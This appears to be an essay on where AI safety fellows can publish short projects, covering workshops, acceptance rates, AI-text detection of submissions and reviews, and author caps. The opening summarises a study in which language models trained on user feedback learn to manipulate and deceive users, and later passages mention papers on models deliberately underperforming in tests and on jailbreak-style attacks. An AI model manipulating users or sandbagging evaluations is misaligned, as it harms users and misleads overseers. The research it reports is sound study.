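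Unlike the workshop abstract, the preprint's abstract includes the 2% result and a second attempted remedy, mixing safety training data into the process, which also had limited success. For the conference version, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues kept the main findings and made the claims more cautious. They say that manipulation arises "in our settings", while the preprint referred to "domains of practical LLM usage". They no longer say that the models "surgically" target vulnerable users, and they replaced "cautionary tale" with "case study". The paper also has an appendix on the design's obvious weakness, which is whether the simulated users and conversations are realistic.

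The caution may predate ICLR's review, since a reader of an early draft of the forum post had already made a similar point. The reader asked whether this kind of training can lead to manipulation or reliably does so in the experiments. The reply was that it reliably does in the experiments, which suggests that it can with real users. The reader later wrote that the published post made this clearer. Someone else asked whether standard safety tests would catch the problem if they included signs of a vulnerable user, and one of the researchers promised to try it. The researchers got these comments, which are the kind a good workshop reviewer makes, without having to meet a submission deadline.

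The project was also unusually well supported. It had six authors, MATS funding for two of them, a co-lead with a national fellowship, computing time from two research centres and free model access from Anthropic and OpenAI. A fellow working alone is unlikely to have a conference-length paper ready by early November.

### Stopping at a workshop paper or carrying on

Almost all the scholars in the 2024 extension told MATS they wanted to continue their research. After ten weeks they had generally just begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS where they produced work outsiders could judge. One scholar, Sara Price, called it "actually the most valuable part of MATS", partly because it left more time to explore independently.

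Some mentors aim for the main track from the start. The MATS mentor who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team told applicants in 2025 that all the mentor's recent scholars had published a co-first-author paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. These scholars worked in pairs for 12 weeks and often took an extension of three to twelve months to finish. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a trial research problem, around 32 of them go on to a five-week online phase that ends with a two-week research sprint, and about eight reach the main programme. These results came from strong fellows with an experienced supervisor and enough time, so they don't show that the average fellow should hold out for a main-track paper.

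The main reason to stop is that a fellow could use the four months, which is longer than the original project, to start a second one, with better judgement about which question to choose. An extension also doesn't guarantee a good result. The 2024 scholars were split equally between those who fell below, met and exceeded their initial goals for output. And some findings are small. The same DeepMind mentor helped eight to ten people who never reached the main programme write papers based on their two-week sprints. A project of that size can be complete at four pages, and stretching it to nine would waste the author's and reviewers' time.

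A fellow could stop even earlier, at a forum post. MATS counts a post as a published result, and the thread about the user-feedback project shows that a post can attract useful criticism within days. That may well be enough for a fellow who mainly wants other safety researchers to know about a result, but it does little for the scholars who named their publication record as an obstacle. A fellow who has written a four-page workshop paper can also turn it into a post in an afternoon. In 2024, LASR Labs expected its teams to produce both a paper and a blog post.

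The decision to extend a project should depend on whether more work could change its conclusion. Our fellow's classifier works on one model and one dataset, so readers will first ask whether it works on others. A few more months could answer that, and either answer would matter, so the project is a good candidate for an extension. A fellow who has already clearly shown a specific error in someone else's method would gain much less. Both should write the workshop paper first, because MATS turned down 14 of the 50 scholars who applied to extend in 2024, and a draft is useful whether or not they get the extension.

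## SoLaR and the alignment and red-teaming workshops

A fellow with a finished draft needs a workshop whose theme covers it, and a workshop that suited last year's fellows may not run again. For example, the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop (SoLaR), which accepted the user-feedback paper by Williams and colleagues, had rules that suited short projects unusually well. It ran in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but does not seem to have run in 2026.

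### SoLaR's terms

In SoLaR's 2025 call for papers, the organisers asked for papers of up to five pages, plus references and appendices. They also welcomed works in progress, policy papers and position papers. At least two reviewers read each paper in a double-blind process. Authors could submit papers that were also under review at NeurIPS or the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which hosted the workshop that year. The 2024 call had nearly identical terms, except that the permitted conferences were NeurIPS and ICLR.

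The five-page limit probably helps small projects most. A workshop that takes nine pages will receive full conference papers, and a fellow with one experiment has to compete with them. With five pages, everyone has to choose one main result. SoLaR also set no minimum length, and in 2024 it let authors use the template of either permitted conference, so a fellow who planned to expand the paper for ICLR could start in the right format.

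SoLaR seems to have followed through on its offer to consider unfinished work. In 2023, it accepted a paper comparing ways to train a probe for a language model's internal representation of truth. According to the abstract on NeurIPS's page for the workshop, the new training objective "tentatively" did better than the standard one. Two other papers that year were about detecting signs of hallucination or lying in a model's internal activity, so our fellow's classifier would have fitted in easily.

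Other terms were less helpful. Two reviews aren't many for someone who mainly wants feedback, although SoLaR promised to show authors their reviews. It put every accepted paper on its website, so it didn't suit anyone who wanted to keep a half-finished result private. It refused scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue, but few fellows have such a paper.

SoLaR had a separate sociotechnical track, with its own reviewers, for work from fields such as philosophy, law and policy. The track could take policy papers already published in archival venues outside machine learning, such as law journals. It would have suited many of the 45 or so policy and governance projects in SPAR's spring round, since an ordinary machine learning workshop might assign them reviewers who expect experiments.

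SoLaR's 2024 deadline was also generous, falling on 14 September, 15 days after the date NeurIPS (2024) suggested for workshop submissions. By then, a LASR team from that summer's round would have done almost ten weeks of research. SoLaR sent its decisions 25 days later, on 9 October. Under the fixed decision date that NeurIPS set for 2026, the same submission deadline would have left 15 days for reviewing.

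### Safety and fairness researchers at one workshop

SoLaR's organisers wanted AI safety researchers to work with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). Both groups study harm from AI, but safety researchers tend to concentrate on what more capable systems might do, and FATE researchers on harms that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination. The NeurIPS page for the 2024 workshop lists this divide, and another between technical and policy researchers, as gaps that SoLaR meant to bridge.

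The organisers invited speakers from both sides. In 2023, Deborah Raji spoke about evaluating real-world harms, and Owain Evans spoke about whether language models can reason without writing out their steps. The panel at SoLaR (2024) included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher. The organisers planned to ask the panel whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more general and human-like language models.

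The accepted papers were just as mixed. The 2024 list includes papers on models that deliberately underperform in tests, gender bias in generated job interviews, and legal liability for AI agents. At least six of the papers are mainly about policy. It is hard to tell from a programme whether the two groups learned much from each other, but they had a chance to during a two-hour poster session. Almost any safety paper was on topic, but the drawback for a fellow was that many of the people walking past the poster worked on something else.

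### Three editions, then a gap

SoLaR accepted more than 50 papers in 2023, 71 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The lists don't include the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated. Six of the 2024 papers (about 8%) were spotlights, including the one by Williams and colleagues. A spotlight is much better evidence of quality than acceptance alone.

The best paper of 2023, which had three authors, found that a leading model's safeguards were much weaker in languages with little safety training data. A fellow could plausibly have run a first version of that test in a few weeks, though coming up with the idea would have been harder.

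In 2025, the workshop moved from NeurIPS to COLM in Montreal (SoLaR, 2025). The 25 papers in SoLaR's *Accepted Papers* for that year cover topics including attacks on safety training, legal reasoning, privacy, and biased language in Icelandic. None of the titles is about deception or hidden abilities, which were the subject of several papers in 2024. With so few papers, this could be chance, or safety researchers may have been less likely to submit to a newer conference.

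The move also brought the deadline forward by eleven weeks, from 14 September in 2024 to 27 June. A fellow who starts on 1 June and works for twelve weeks could finish three weeks before the old deadline. The new one leaves less than four weeks to produce a result, so a workshop can return and still be useless to a programme that relied on its old date.

SoLaR is not on the 2026 workshop lists of ICML or NeurIPS, and there seems to be no call for a 2026 edition at COLM. *COLM 2026* (Artzi, 2026) lists 14 April as the deadline for workshop proposals and 12 May as the date for decisions. It is unclear whether SoLaR's organisers applied anywhere. They may have stopped, since running a workshop is a lot of unpaid work. SoLaR could be confused with the similarly named Workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, which NeurIPS hosted in 2025 (*Keynote — Aylin Caliskan*, 2025),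 while SoLaR was at COLM.

### Pluralistic Alignment and Red Teaming GenAI

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at ICML 2026 and Red Teaming GenAI at NeurIPS 2024 are more specialised and make a useful comparison. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its flaws before somebody else does.

| | SoLaR, COLM 2025 | Pluralistic Alignment, ICML 2026 | Red Teaming GenAI, NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
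| Main text | Up to 5 pages | 4–8 pages | 4–9 pages |
| Review | Double-blind, at least two reviewers | Double-blind, at least three reviewers | Double-blind |
| Authors' help with reviewing | Not requested | One author must review | Authors asked to nominate a reviewer |
| Scope | Harms, safety and governance of language models | Technical, philosophical and policy work on differing values | Attacks, defences and measurement of risks |

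A four-page paper meets the length rules of all three workshops. But the upper limits for Pluralistic Alignment and Red Teaming GenAI match those of the ICML and NeurIPS main tracks. Researchers can therefore submit a full conference paper to either workshop without shortening it, so a small project faces tougher competition there than at SoLaR.

Pluralistic Alignment was as open as SoLaR to works in progress, position papers and policy papers, and it promised an extra reviewer. At least one author of every submission had to agree to review for the workshop, so a fellow with no co-authors would have to review, perhaps for the first time. The two-week reviewing period overlapped with the last week of SPAR's spring round. Reviewing is good practice, since fellows who want academic careers will have to learn it eventually, but fellows should set aside a day or two for it.

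The published schedule for Pluralistic Alignment had four keynotes, a panel and a 90-minute poster session that was also a coffee break, but no talks by authors. SoLaR in 2024 and Red Teaming GenAI each chose six accepted papers for short talks, so a newcomer had a small chance of speaking to the whole workshop.

The NeurIPS workshop *Red Teaming GenAI* lists 38 accepted papers, including six with talks. Some describe automated ways to find failures, and others measure how much training text a model has memorised or whether developers' attempts to remove information from a model worked. A few are about practice, such as a 20-author paper on lessons from testing 100 commercial products. One of the 38 papers has a single author.

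Red teaming suits a three-month project because researchers can often test an existing model without training one. A review decision within weeks is also more useful than in most fields, because a result about one version of a model may be of little interest a year later. The organisers of Red Teaming GenAI wrote that tests need constant updating because developers tune their models to the existing ones.

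Four projects appeared both at SoLaR and at Red Teaming GenAI the next day, and one of them had a different title at each. The four included the single-author paper and a 16-author paper with a negative result, which reported that attacks developed on some models mostly failed to transfer to others. The 16-author paper was a spotlight at SoLaR and a talk at Red Teaming GenAI. Because of this overlap, anyone reading a CV should check whether two workshop acceptances refer to the same project.

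Neither workshop has been held regularly at one conference. Pluralistic Alignment began at NeurIPS in December 2024, and the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* was held at ICML 19 months later. The NeurIPS 2026 list does not include another workshop named Red Teaming GenAI.

### How conferences choose workshops

Workshops come and go because each conference chooses its programme afresh every year. Organisers submit a proposal with a theme, a schedule and a list of speakers, and a successful workshop has no right to return. In 2026, all three conferences rejected most of the proposals they received:

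- ICML accepted 44 of 247, or 18%, according to Neu and Paquette. It had received about 150 proposals the year before.
- NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%.
- ICLR accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals, or 30%. The number of available rooms set the limit.

Competition to host a NeurIPS workshop has grown quickly. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* that 58 of 167 proposals were accepted (35%). NeurIPS received nearly three times as many proposals in 2026, and its acceptance rate would have fallen much further if it had not spread its workshops over three cities.

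The conferences also judge proposals differently. NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each proposal, while ICLR obtained at least three reviews for each. At ICML, Neu and Paquette read every proposal themselves. They first removed those with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or an unworkable schedule, which left about 70. They were confident that all of these would have made great workshops, but they had room for only 44 and rejected more than a third of them.

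The two chairs made the final selection by grouping similar proposals and comparing them side by side. They admit that some of these decisions reflected their personal taste. AI agents were the most popular topic. At least 60 proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in their titles, and the chairs accepted only a handful of these. NeurIPS similarly received many proposals on language models in 2024 and turned down strong ones to leave space for other topics.

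In its call for workshop proposals, ICML gives "AI Safety" as an example of a theme that many people care about but that "will not likely distinguish your proposal from other proposals". It recommends a narrower theme, such as how models represent uncertainty when conditions change, and asks organisers to consider whether a dozen other groups will propose almost the same thing.

This advice counts against workshops like SoLaR. A broad theme helps fellows because almost any safety project fits it, but it also makes a workshop proposal look similar to competing ones. Still, ICML accepted the fairly broad Trustworthy AI for Good, and NeurIPS accepted it again for December.

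### Should workshops return every year?

ICML also tells organisers that a first or second edition is more likely to succeed than a long-running workshop, because it wants to give new people and new themes a chance. The 2026 results are consistent with this. Eight of the 44 titles include a label for a second or third edition, and none has a label for a later edition. Neu and Paquette write that they sometimes chose a returning group and sometimes a new group with the same topic. ICLR's chairs similarly tried to avoid repeating topics, speakers and organisers across the programme.

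NeurIPS seems more willing than ICML to accept long-running workshop series. Its 2026 list includes the eighth Robot Learning Workshop and the sixth Workshop on Mathematical Reasoning and AI. The highest edition number in the title of a safety workshop on the list is three, for Agents in the Wild, which held its second edition at ICML in July. SoLaR's fourth edition would have been at a disadvantage at ICML, but not obviously at NeurIPS.

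The chairs have a good case. There are far more sound proposals than rooms, so each automatic renewal takes a place from a new workshop. Research interests also change quickly, as the 60 proposals on agents suggest. Without some turnover, a few established groups could decide for years which topics get a workshop and who speaks at it.

Fellowship programmes would still prefer more predictable outlets, because a programme that starts in June has to help fellows choose projects about ten weeks before NeurIPS publishes its list of workshops. When a workshop disappears, fellows also lose reviewers who knew the topic and past papers that showed what those reviewers would accept. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has been a steadier outlet, but only for mechanistic interpretability research.

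The chairs are probably right, because most fellows need a workshop on their theme, but it doesn't have to be the same one each year. The dates also change less than the list of workshops. NeurIPS suggested a submission deadline of 30 August in 2024 and 29 August in 2026, so a summer programme can plan for a deadline at the end of August and let each fellow choose a workshop once the list is out.

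Fellowship programmes could also propose their own workshops. ICML asks for a proposal of only two pages, favours first editions and recommends five or six organisers, so a programme with experienced mentors could manage it. The main obstacle is the new NeurIPS rule on conflicts of interest, which might stop organisers' own fellows from submitting. Two programmes could avoid this problem by each running a workshop that the other's fellows can submit to, but both proposals would have to be accepted.

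Smaller conferences are another option. COLM 2026 included a new workshop on how AI agents behave, which organisers advertised on the website of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in *Agent Behavior Workshop @ COLM 2026* (ACL, 2026). ACL (2026) also carried a call for the first workshop on pluralistic value alignment of language models, in Zhuhai, China, in November. Its deadline was 15 August, in the eleventh week of a project that began on 1 June. ACL workshops have traditionally published their papers, so fellows should check the archival rules before submitting to a workshop like this.

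### Safety workshops at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has plenty of workshops for safety researchers this December, but none is about AI safety in general. The table groups the most relevant ones by theme, judging by their titles.

| Theme | Workshops |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science (Sydney); Interpreting Agent Behavior (Sydney); Interpretability for Discovery (Atlanta) |
| Security | Foundations of Language Model Security (Paris) |
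| Safety of AI agents | Agents in the Wild (Sydney); Who Verifies the Agents? (Sydney) |
| Evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation (Sydney); Can We Trust the Judge? (Atlanta); Evaluation of Interactive Agents (Atlanta) |
| Alignment with users | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems (Sydney); PALM, on personalised and aligned memory (Paris) |
| Privacy | Beyond Private Training (Sydney); Privacy in the Era of Large Opaque Models (Paris) |
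| Social effects | Trustworthy AI for Good (Paris); AI for Peace (Paris); Child Safety in AI (Atlanta) |

The workshops cover interpretability, evaluation and AI agents well. Red-teaming papers would probably fit best at the language model security workshop or, if they concern agents, at Agents in the Wild. No workshop is an obvious fit for a paper on a model that deceives its developers, though several of the evaluation and agent workshops might accept it.

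Policy fellows have the fewest workshops to choose from. ICML had a workshop on technical AI governance in July, but the only workshop on the NeurIPS list with "governance" in its title is AI-Native Academia, where the word refers to the governance of conferences. SoLaR's sociotechnical track has no clear replacement. Someone who finished a governance paper in August could have submitted it to Trustworthy AI for Good or AI for Peace, if it suited either, or waited for the 2027 conferences.

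For the fellow with the classifier, Interpretability as a Science looks like the closest match in theme, but it is in Sydney. Trustworthy AI for Good, in Paris, would have been far cheaper to attend from London, and a tool for detecting false answers is a reasonable fit for it.

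## The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps people can understand. Researchers usually examine the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes for a given input) to find the parts that produce a particular behaviour.

Like red teaming, mechanistic interpretability suits fellowships because newcomers can work on existing models. Its main workshop has run three times, with 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. The programme chairs who ran the 2026 reviewing struggled with submissions that seemed to be mostly AI-generated. They sometimes read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it claimed, despite being experts in the subject. They then ran an AI-text detector on every submission and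 review from all three editions.

### Three editions and their terms

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took papers of up to four or eight pages and reviewed them double-blind. Besides ordinary experiments, it invited negative results, software, coding tutorials and clear explanations of confusing concepts. It barred work already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal, but allowed papers from other workshops. It accepted 93 papers, 65% of submissions, and gave cash prizes to the best three, including $1,000 for first place.

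In 2025, submissions were limited to four or nine pages. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) invited replications and critiques. The organisers promised to consider inconclusive results if the authors were clear about their work's weaknesses, but said they would reject papers that played down major limitations. This is a good rule for fellows, who often run out of time before they can settle a question. The organisers also asked first authors to volunteer as reviewers, but didn't require it.

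More than 600 people attended that edition, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. They planned the 2026 programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, which is roughly about whether to concentrate on methods that are useful now or to aim for a full understanding of how models work.

The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted at ICML, which the workshop would have turned away in 2024.

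### Why submissions grew

Submissions have been growing faster. Between the first two deadlines, which were almost 15 months apart, they grew at a rate that would double them about every 13 months. They grew by even more before the third deadline, less than nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about six and a half months. The chairs point out that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly what ICLR received in 2022.

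They think AI tools probably played a significant part, but they did not try to separate the tools' effect from the ordinary growth of a young field. The workshop's rules probably also contributed, since authors with a paper accepted at ICML could now present it to a second audience with very little extra work.

Solo-authored papers account for about a quarter of the 658 additional submissions. They rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of submissions) to over 190 in 2026 (24%). Papers with two or more authors rose from about 130 to 610, so submissions would have more than quadrupled even without any growth in solo papers.

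Individuals also submitted more papers. People with at least two first-author papers at the same edition accounted for about 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026. One person was first author on six. The first author normally does most of the work, so one person probably could not have given six papers proper attention.

### The acceptance rate with and without virtual posters

The workshop had space for roughly 200 posters at the venue in Seoul. The chairs did not want to reject papers that met the workshop's standard just because space was short, so they created a tier of virtual posters for those that didn't get a place. This was a sensible workaround, although ICML had told organisers that workshops would take place in person.

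In June 2026, a claim circulated that the workshop had accepted fewer than 200 of 800 submissions. This figure probably excludes virtual posters, because it closely matches the number of in-person poster places. About 25% of submissions could get an in-person place. If so, the full acceptance rate was higher, but it's unclear by how much. With 200 virtual posters it would have been 50%, and with about 320 it would have matched the 2024 rate of 65%. If the figure did include virtual posters, the workshop was about as selective as a main conference track and much more selective than in 2024.

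A fellow with a virtual poster can still call the paper accepted, since it had to meet the same standard as in-person posters. A virtual poster has the same drawbacks as any remote presentation.

### Screening out 59 papers

Before reviewing began, the chairs ran two automated checks on all 801 submissions, one for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-generated and one for invented references. A chair read every paper that either check flagged. The chairs rejected 59 papers (7%) without review, but only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious, so an author could use AI heavily and still get a review.

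NeurIPS was much stricter in its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a point of view. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 submissions to the track, or 18%, and warned that another 123 faced rejection unless their authors showed that they had followed the rules (NeurIPS, 2026). A draft that is acceptable at one venue could be rejected at another, so fellows should check each venue's policy.

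### Which papers the detector flagged

The workshop's chairs used Pangram, the same commercial detector as the position paper track, with the same thresholds. NeurIPS explains that Pangram normally splits a text into passages of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram flags. A score of 100% therefore means that every passage appears to contain some AI writing, not that AI wrote every word.

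Over 90% of the spotlights, the accepted papers that the workshop highlighted, had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged as AI-generated. AI-detection scores rose steadily from the spotlights to the rejected papers, and papers flagged as heavily AI-generated were accepted much less often than those rated human-written. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors tended to have higher scores than average.

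The desk-rejected papers also had high Pangram scores, but that is weak evidence because the chairs had used Pangram to find many of them. The reviewers' decisions are more informative, though the scores don't show why the AI-written papers did badly. The research may have been worse, or reviewers may have disliked the style. A fellow with a good result and a chatbot's draft would be wise to rewrite the draft, but rewriting might not have got a weak paper accepted.

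### What Pangram can and can't detect

Pangram seems good at recognising AI-written text. NeurIPS ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, held before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged fewer than half of the passages in each. The position paper chairs also had a language model alter passages from ten of those papers. Pangram did not flag passages that the model had proofread or lightly copy-edited, but it did flag passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage in which AI had completed the last 20% or less.

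An independent audit was also favourable to Pangram. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the University of Chicago, compared it with three other detectors, two of them commercial. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, only Pangram met the researchers' standard on text from all four language models tested. The researchers warn that its accuracy will probably change as language models improve and people use "humanizer" tools to disguise AI text, so institutions should keep testing it.

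The results also depend on the length of the passages. When NeurIPS cut them to about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 43% to 13%. Shorter passages make it easier to locate the AI writing, but Pangram also misses more of it. Ten papers written by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the longer passages, but none did with the shorter ones. A paper's exact score therefore means little unless you know how the detector divided the text.

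A more basic limitation is that Pangram measures writing style, so its scores don't show who did the research. A fellow who spent twelve weeks running careful experiments and then had a chatbot write them up might score 100%, while someone who had an AI agent design and run everything might score zero by describing the results in their own words. The workshop's chairs accept AI assistance in research and think it is particularly useful for authors whose first language isn't English, but they object to authors putting their names to papers they can't explain or defend.

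### AI-written reviews

Almost every review in 2024 read as human-written. By 2026, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and every passage in 17% of them. Most reviews contain only a few passages, so these scores are cruder than those for papers. The share was similar at ICLR 2026, where the company behind Pangram classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The company has an interest in such findings, and it gave the workshop's chairs free use of its detector.

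Entirely AI-written reviews are a serious problem for fellows who submit mainly for feedback, because they could have asked a chatbot for comments without waiting five weeks. If a paper gets three reviews and the AI-written ones are spread at random, there is a 43% chance that at least one is entirely AI-written.

AI-generated reviews also gave AI-generated papers higher scores than human-written reviews did. The chairs looked only at papers and reviews that the detector could classify with confidence. Heavily AI-generated papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

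Those averages could mislead if the two kinds of review went to different papers, so the chairs also compared reviews of the same paper. Among the 24 heavily AI-generated papers with at least one review of each kind, the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average, and higher ratings on all four of the more specific measures. If one of a paper's three reviews is 1.38 points too generous, the paper's average rises by almost half a point, which could easily decide a borderline case.

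The paired comparison rules out differences between papers as the cause of the gap, but not differences between reviewers. Language models may prefer text that resembles their own, or people who hand their reviewing to a chatbot may be less careful and would give any paper a generous score. With only 24 papers, the size of the gap is also uncertain. Still, the result is worrying because the papers that most need a careful human reader can pass review more easily without one.

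### Naming the authors of rejected papers

The chairs suggest that workshops publish all submissions, including rejected ones, with their authors' names once double-blind review is over. At most workshops only accepted papers become public, so an author risks almost nothing by submitting a bad paper. Embarrassment might well deter some people. When the chairs asked authors for permission to show their heavily AI-generated abstracts as examples, nearly all refused.

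The main objection is that ICLR has always named authors on rejected papers and has still been overloaded. Public rejection probably does little to deter people with no reputation to lose. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review, and ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of those. It expects many more such submissions for 2027 and has added limits in addition to naming.

The policy has a real drawback for first-time authors. A fellow who plans to post a preprint will make the work public anyway, but naming would add a permanent record that a workshop had rejected it. An admissions committee could find that record before the fellow has published anything better. This drawback is harder to justify at a workshop than at ICLR, because workshops are meant to be safe places to show unfinished work. Fellows might submit only their safest results, or not submit at all.

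### Publishing automated checks

The chairs also raise the possibility of publishing the results of automated checks beside each paper, such as AI-text scores or warnings about references that may not exist. People who repeatedly submitted careless work would then build up a public record of it.

The case is much stronger for references than for AI-text scores. An author can quickly correct a false warning about a reference, because anyone can look it up, but can't disprove a detector's score in the same way. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer mixed human and AI writing in dozens of trials, and Pangram always classed the result as entirely one or the other. If deBoer's experience is typical, a published score could make a paper with a few AI-written paragraphs look the same as one written entirely by AI.

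Even a very accurate detector would flag some human writing as AI-generated. Chicago Booth gives the example of an institution that tolerates false alarms on no more than 0.5% of human writing. If the same rate applied to whole papers, about four of 801 human-written submissions would be wrongly flagged. A fellow with only one paper couldn't point to earlier work in response, as an established researcher could.

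A private request for evidence would be fairer. For the 123 doubtful submissions, NeurIPS let authors provide a version history that marked a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final version. They had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes. A fellow who has written in an online editor that saves old drafts can provide this history with almost no effort, but it is nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Fellowship programmes should tell participants to keep these drafts from the first week.

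Solo authors may need these workshops most. The position paper track normally rejected papers outright at a score of 90%, but it lowered the threshold to 80% for people who had submitted several solo papers if at least one had reached 90%. The lower threshold would not apply to a fellow with a single paper.

### Limits per author

Limiting submissions, the most direct remedy and one the journal TMLR has adopted, would not have solved the workshop's problem. If everyone with several first-author papers had submitted only one, the 2026 total would have fallen by about 10–15% and still been more than twice the previous year's.

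A fellow normally has only one paper to submit, so a personal limit would rarely matter, but the supervisor's limit can be a problem. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects that under a fixed cap, a senior researcher who supervises many projects can run out of submissions and block junior co-authors who have made only one. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes that when authors exceed a cap, the conference should choose which papers to reject so as to keep as many as possible. It reports up to 19% fewer unnecessary desk rejections on 11 years of ICLR data.

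Shah proposes a cap that gives each author a budget, and each paper uses up less of it when the paper has more authors. For a paper with *a* authors, the main part of the amount deducted is 1/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*. Shah chose this formula because surveys suggest that people give the first author about 1/H of the credit. Adding a co-author who did nothing therefore reduces the first author's deduction and credit by the same proportion, so the first author gains nothing from it.

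Dividing the cost by the number of authors would be easy to exploit. Someone who added nine names to every paper could submit ten times as many papers and keep about 34% of the credit for each, earning about 3.4 times as much credit in total as they could have alone.

Shah also adds a small fixed amount to what every paper counts towards an author's limit. In one example, an author can submit two solo papers, or up to 20 with an unlimited number of co-authors. Each paper then counts as 0.1 + 0.9/H towards a limit of 2. A paper by a LASR team of four and one supervisor would count as about 0.49 for each of them, so the supervisor could submit with four such teams. But a MATS mentor with eight fellows working in pairs would have four three-author papers, each counting as 0.59. The mentor could submit only three, and the fourth pair would have to wait or leave the mentor's name off. Organisers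 would need to choose more generous limits if they wanted to accommodate fellowships.

ICLR's cap of 20 papers is loose enough to avoid this, and fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it last year. ICLR also limits each author to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, which matters more to newcomers. ICLR admits that this rule could encourage established researchers to offer "gift authorships", adding their names to papers they did not work on. Most fellows do not need such an offer, because their supervisor is usually a genuine co-author. Someone without a supervisor might feel pressure to credit a stranger in order to submit a second paper.

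### Asking authors about their papers

Organisers could also question authors directly. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), reports that authors could not answer a TMLR editor's basic questions about their own submissions, such as what problem the paper addresses, what a particular symbol means, and where the main text supports a claim in the abstract.

The objection is that a ten-minute call about each of the 801 submissions would have taken more than 130 hours, although the chairs could have limited the calls to papers that looked doubtful. Of all the remedies, this one would be easiest on first-time authors, because a call tests whether they understand the work and doesn't depend on their reputation or writing style. A fellow who had spent twelve weeks building a classifier could answer all three questions without preparing.

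## BlackboxNLP, TMLR and arXiv: routes to a lasting record

A non-archival workshop paper can be hard to find a few years later. Fellows who want a more durable record can publish in an archival workshop or a journal, but they can publish each result in only one such venue. They can usually put a preprint on arXiv as well.

### BlackboxNLP's archival papers and abstracts

BlackboxNLP is an annual workshop on interpreting language models, held at natural language processing conferences. It covers many of the same topics as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, but BlackboxNLP (2025) let authors choose whether their work would be archival.

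An archival paper has up to eight pages and reports finished, original research. Reviewers read it double-blind, and the Association for Computational Linguistics publishes it in the ACL Anthology, its permanent online collection. A non-archival abstract has two pages and can describe unfinished work or a paper that has appeared elsewhere. It doesn't have to be anonymous, and it isn't included in the Anthology.

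BlackboxNLP formally publishes its archival papers. *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) collects that year's papers in a volume with an ISBN, ready-made citations and a DOI, an identifier that keeps working if the web address changes. The volume includes a software library, a survey, and a finding that a cheaper way of training small language models did worse than the ordinary one, so even a modest or negative result can get a permanent record.

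Authors who publish an archival paper can't publish the same work anywhere else. If our fellow described the classifier in an eight-page archival paper, the main tracks' exemptions for workshop papers would no longer apply. A two-page abstract would leave the fellow free to publish the work elsewhere, but it has little room for evidence, and the fellow would have to cut a four-page paper in half.

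BlackboxNLP added a third kind of submission in 2026, a paper of up to six pages that reproduces an established interpretability result. The organisers want these papers to add proper controls, such as running the same method on an untrained network, or to test the result on new models and datasets. They note that some popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, and that such work is usually hard to publish. A reproduction would suit a twelve-week project very well because the question and method already exist. The instructions for final versions group these papers with the archival ones, so fellows should assume that the same restrictions apply unless the organisers say otherwise.

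The 2026 dates were less convenient for a project that starts on 1 June, because the deadline moved from 15 August, in the project's eleventh week, to 17 July, in its seventh. BlackboxNLP gave reproduction papers until 30 July, still only the ninth week. A SPAR team that finished in mid-May had nearly nine weeks to write up its results for the 17 July deadline. Decisions were due on 8 September, and the workshop was in Budapest in late October.

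Authors could also submit until 28 August if they already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers before authors choose a venue. A fellow who finished in late August couldn't have used this route, because the paper needed to have its reviews by the deadline. The service is also overloaded. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions and 10,636 qualified reviewers in one round.

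### What TMLR asks of a paper

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is an online journal that launched in 2022 and has no submission deadlines. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* require that the evidence support a paper's claims and that at least some of the journal's readers be interested in the findings. A paper that meets both criteria should be accepted "even if the contribution or significance of the work is modest".

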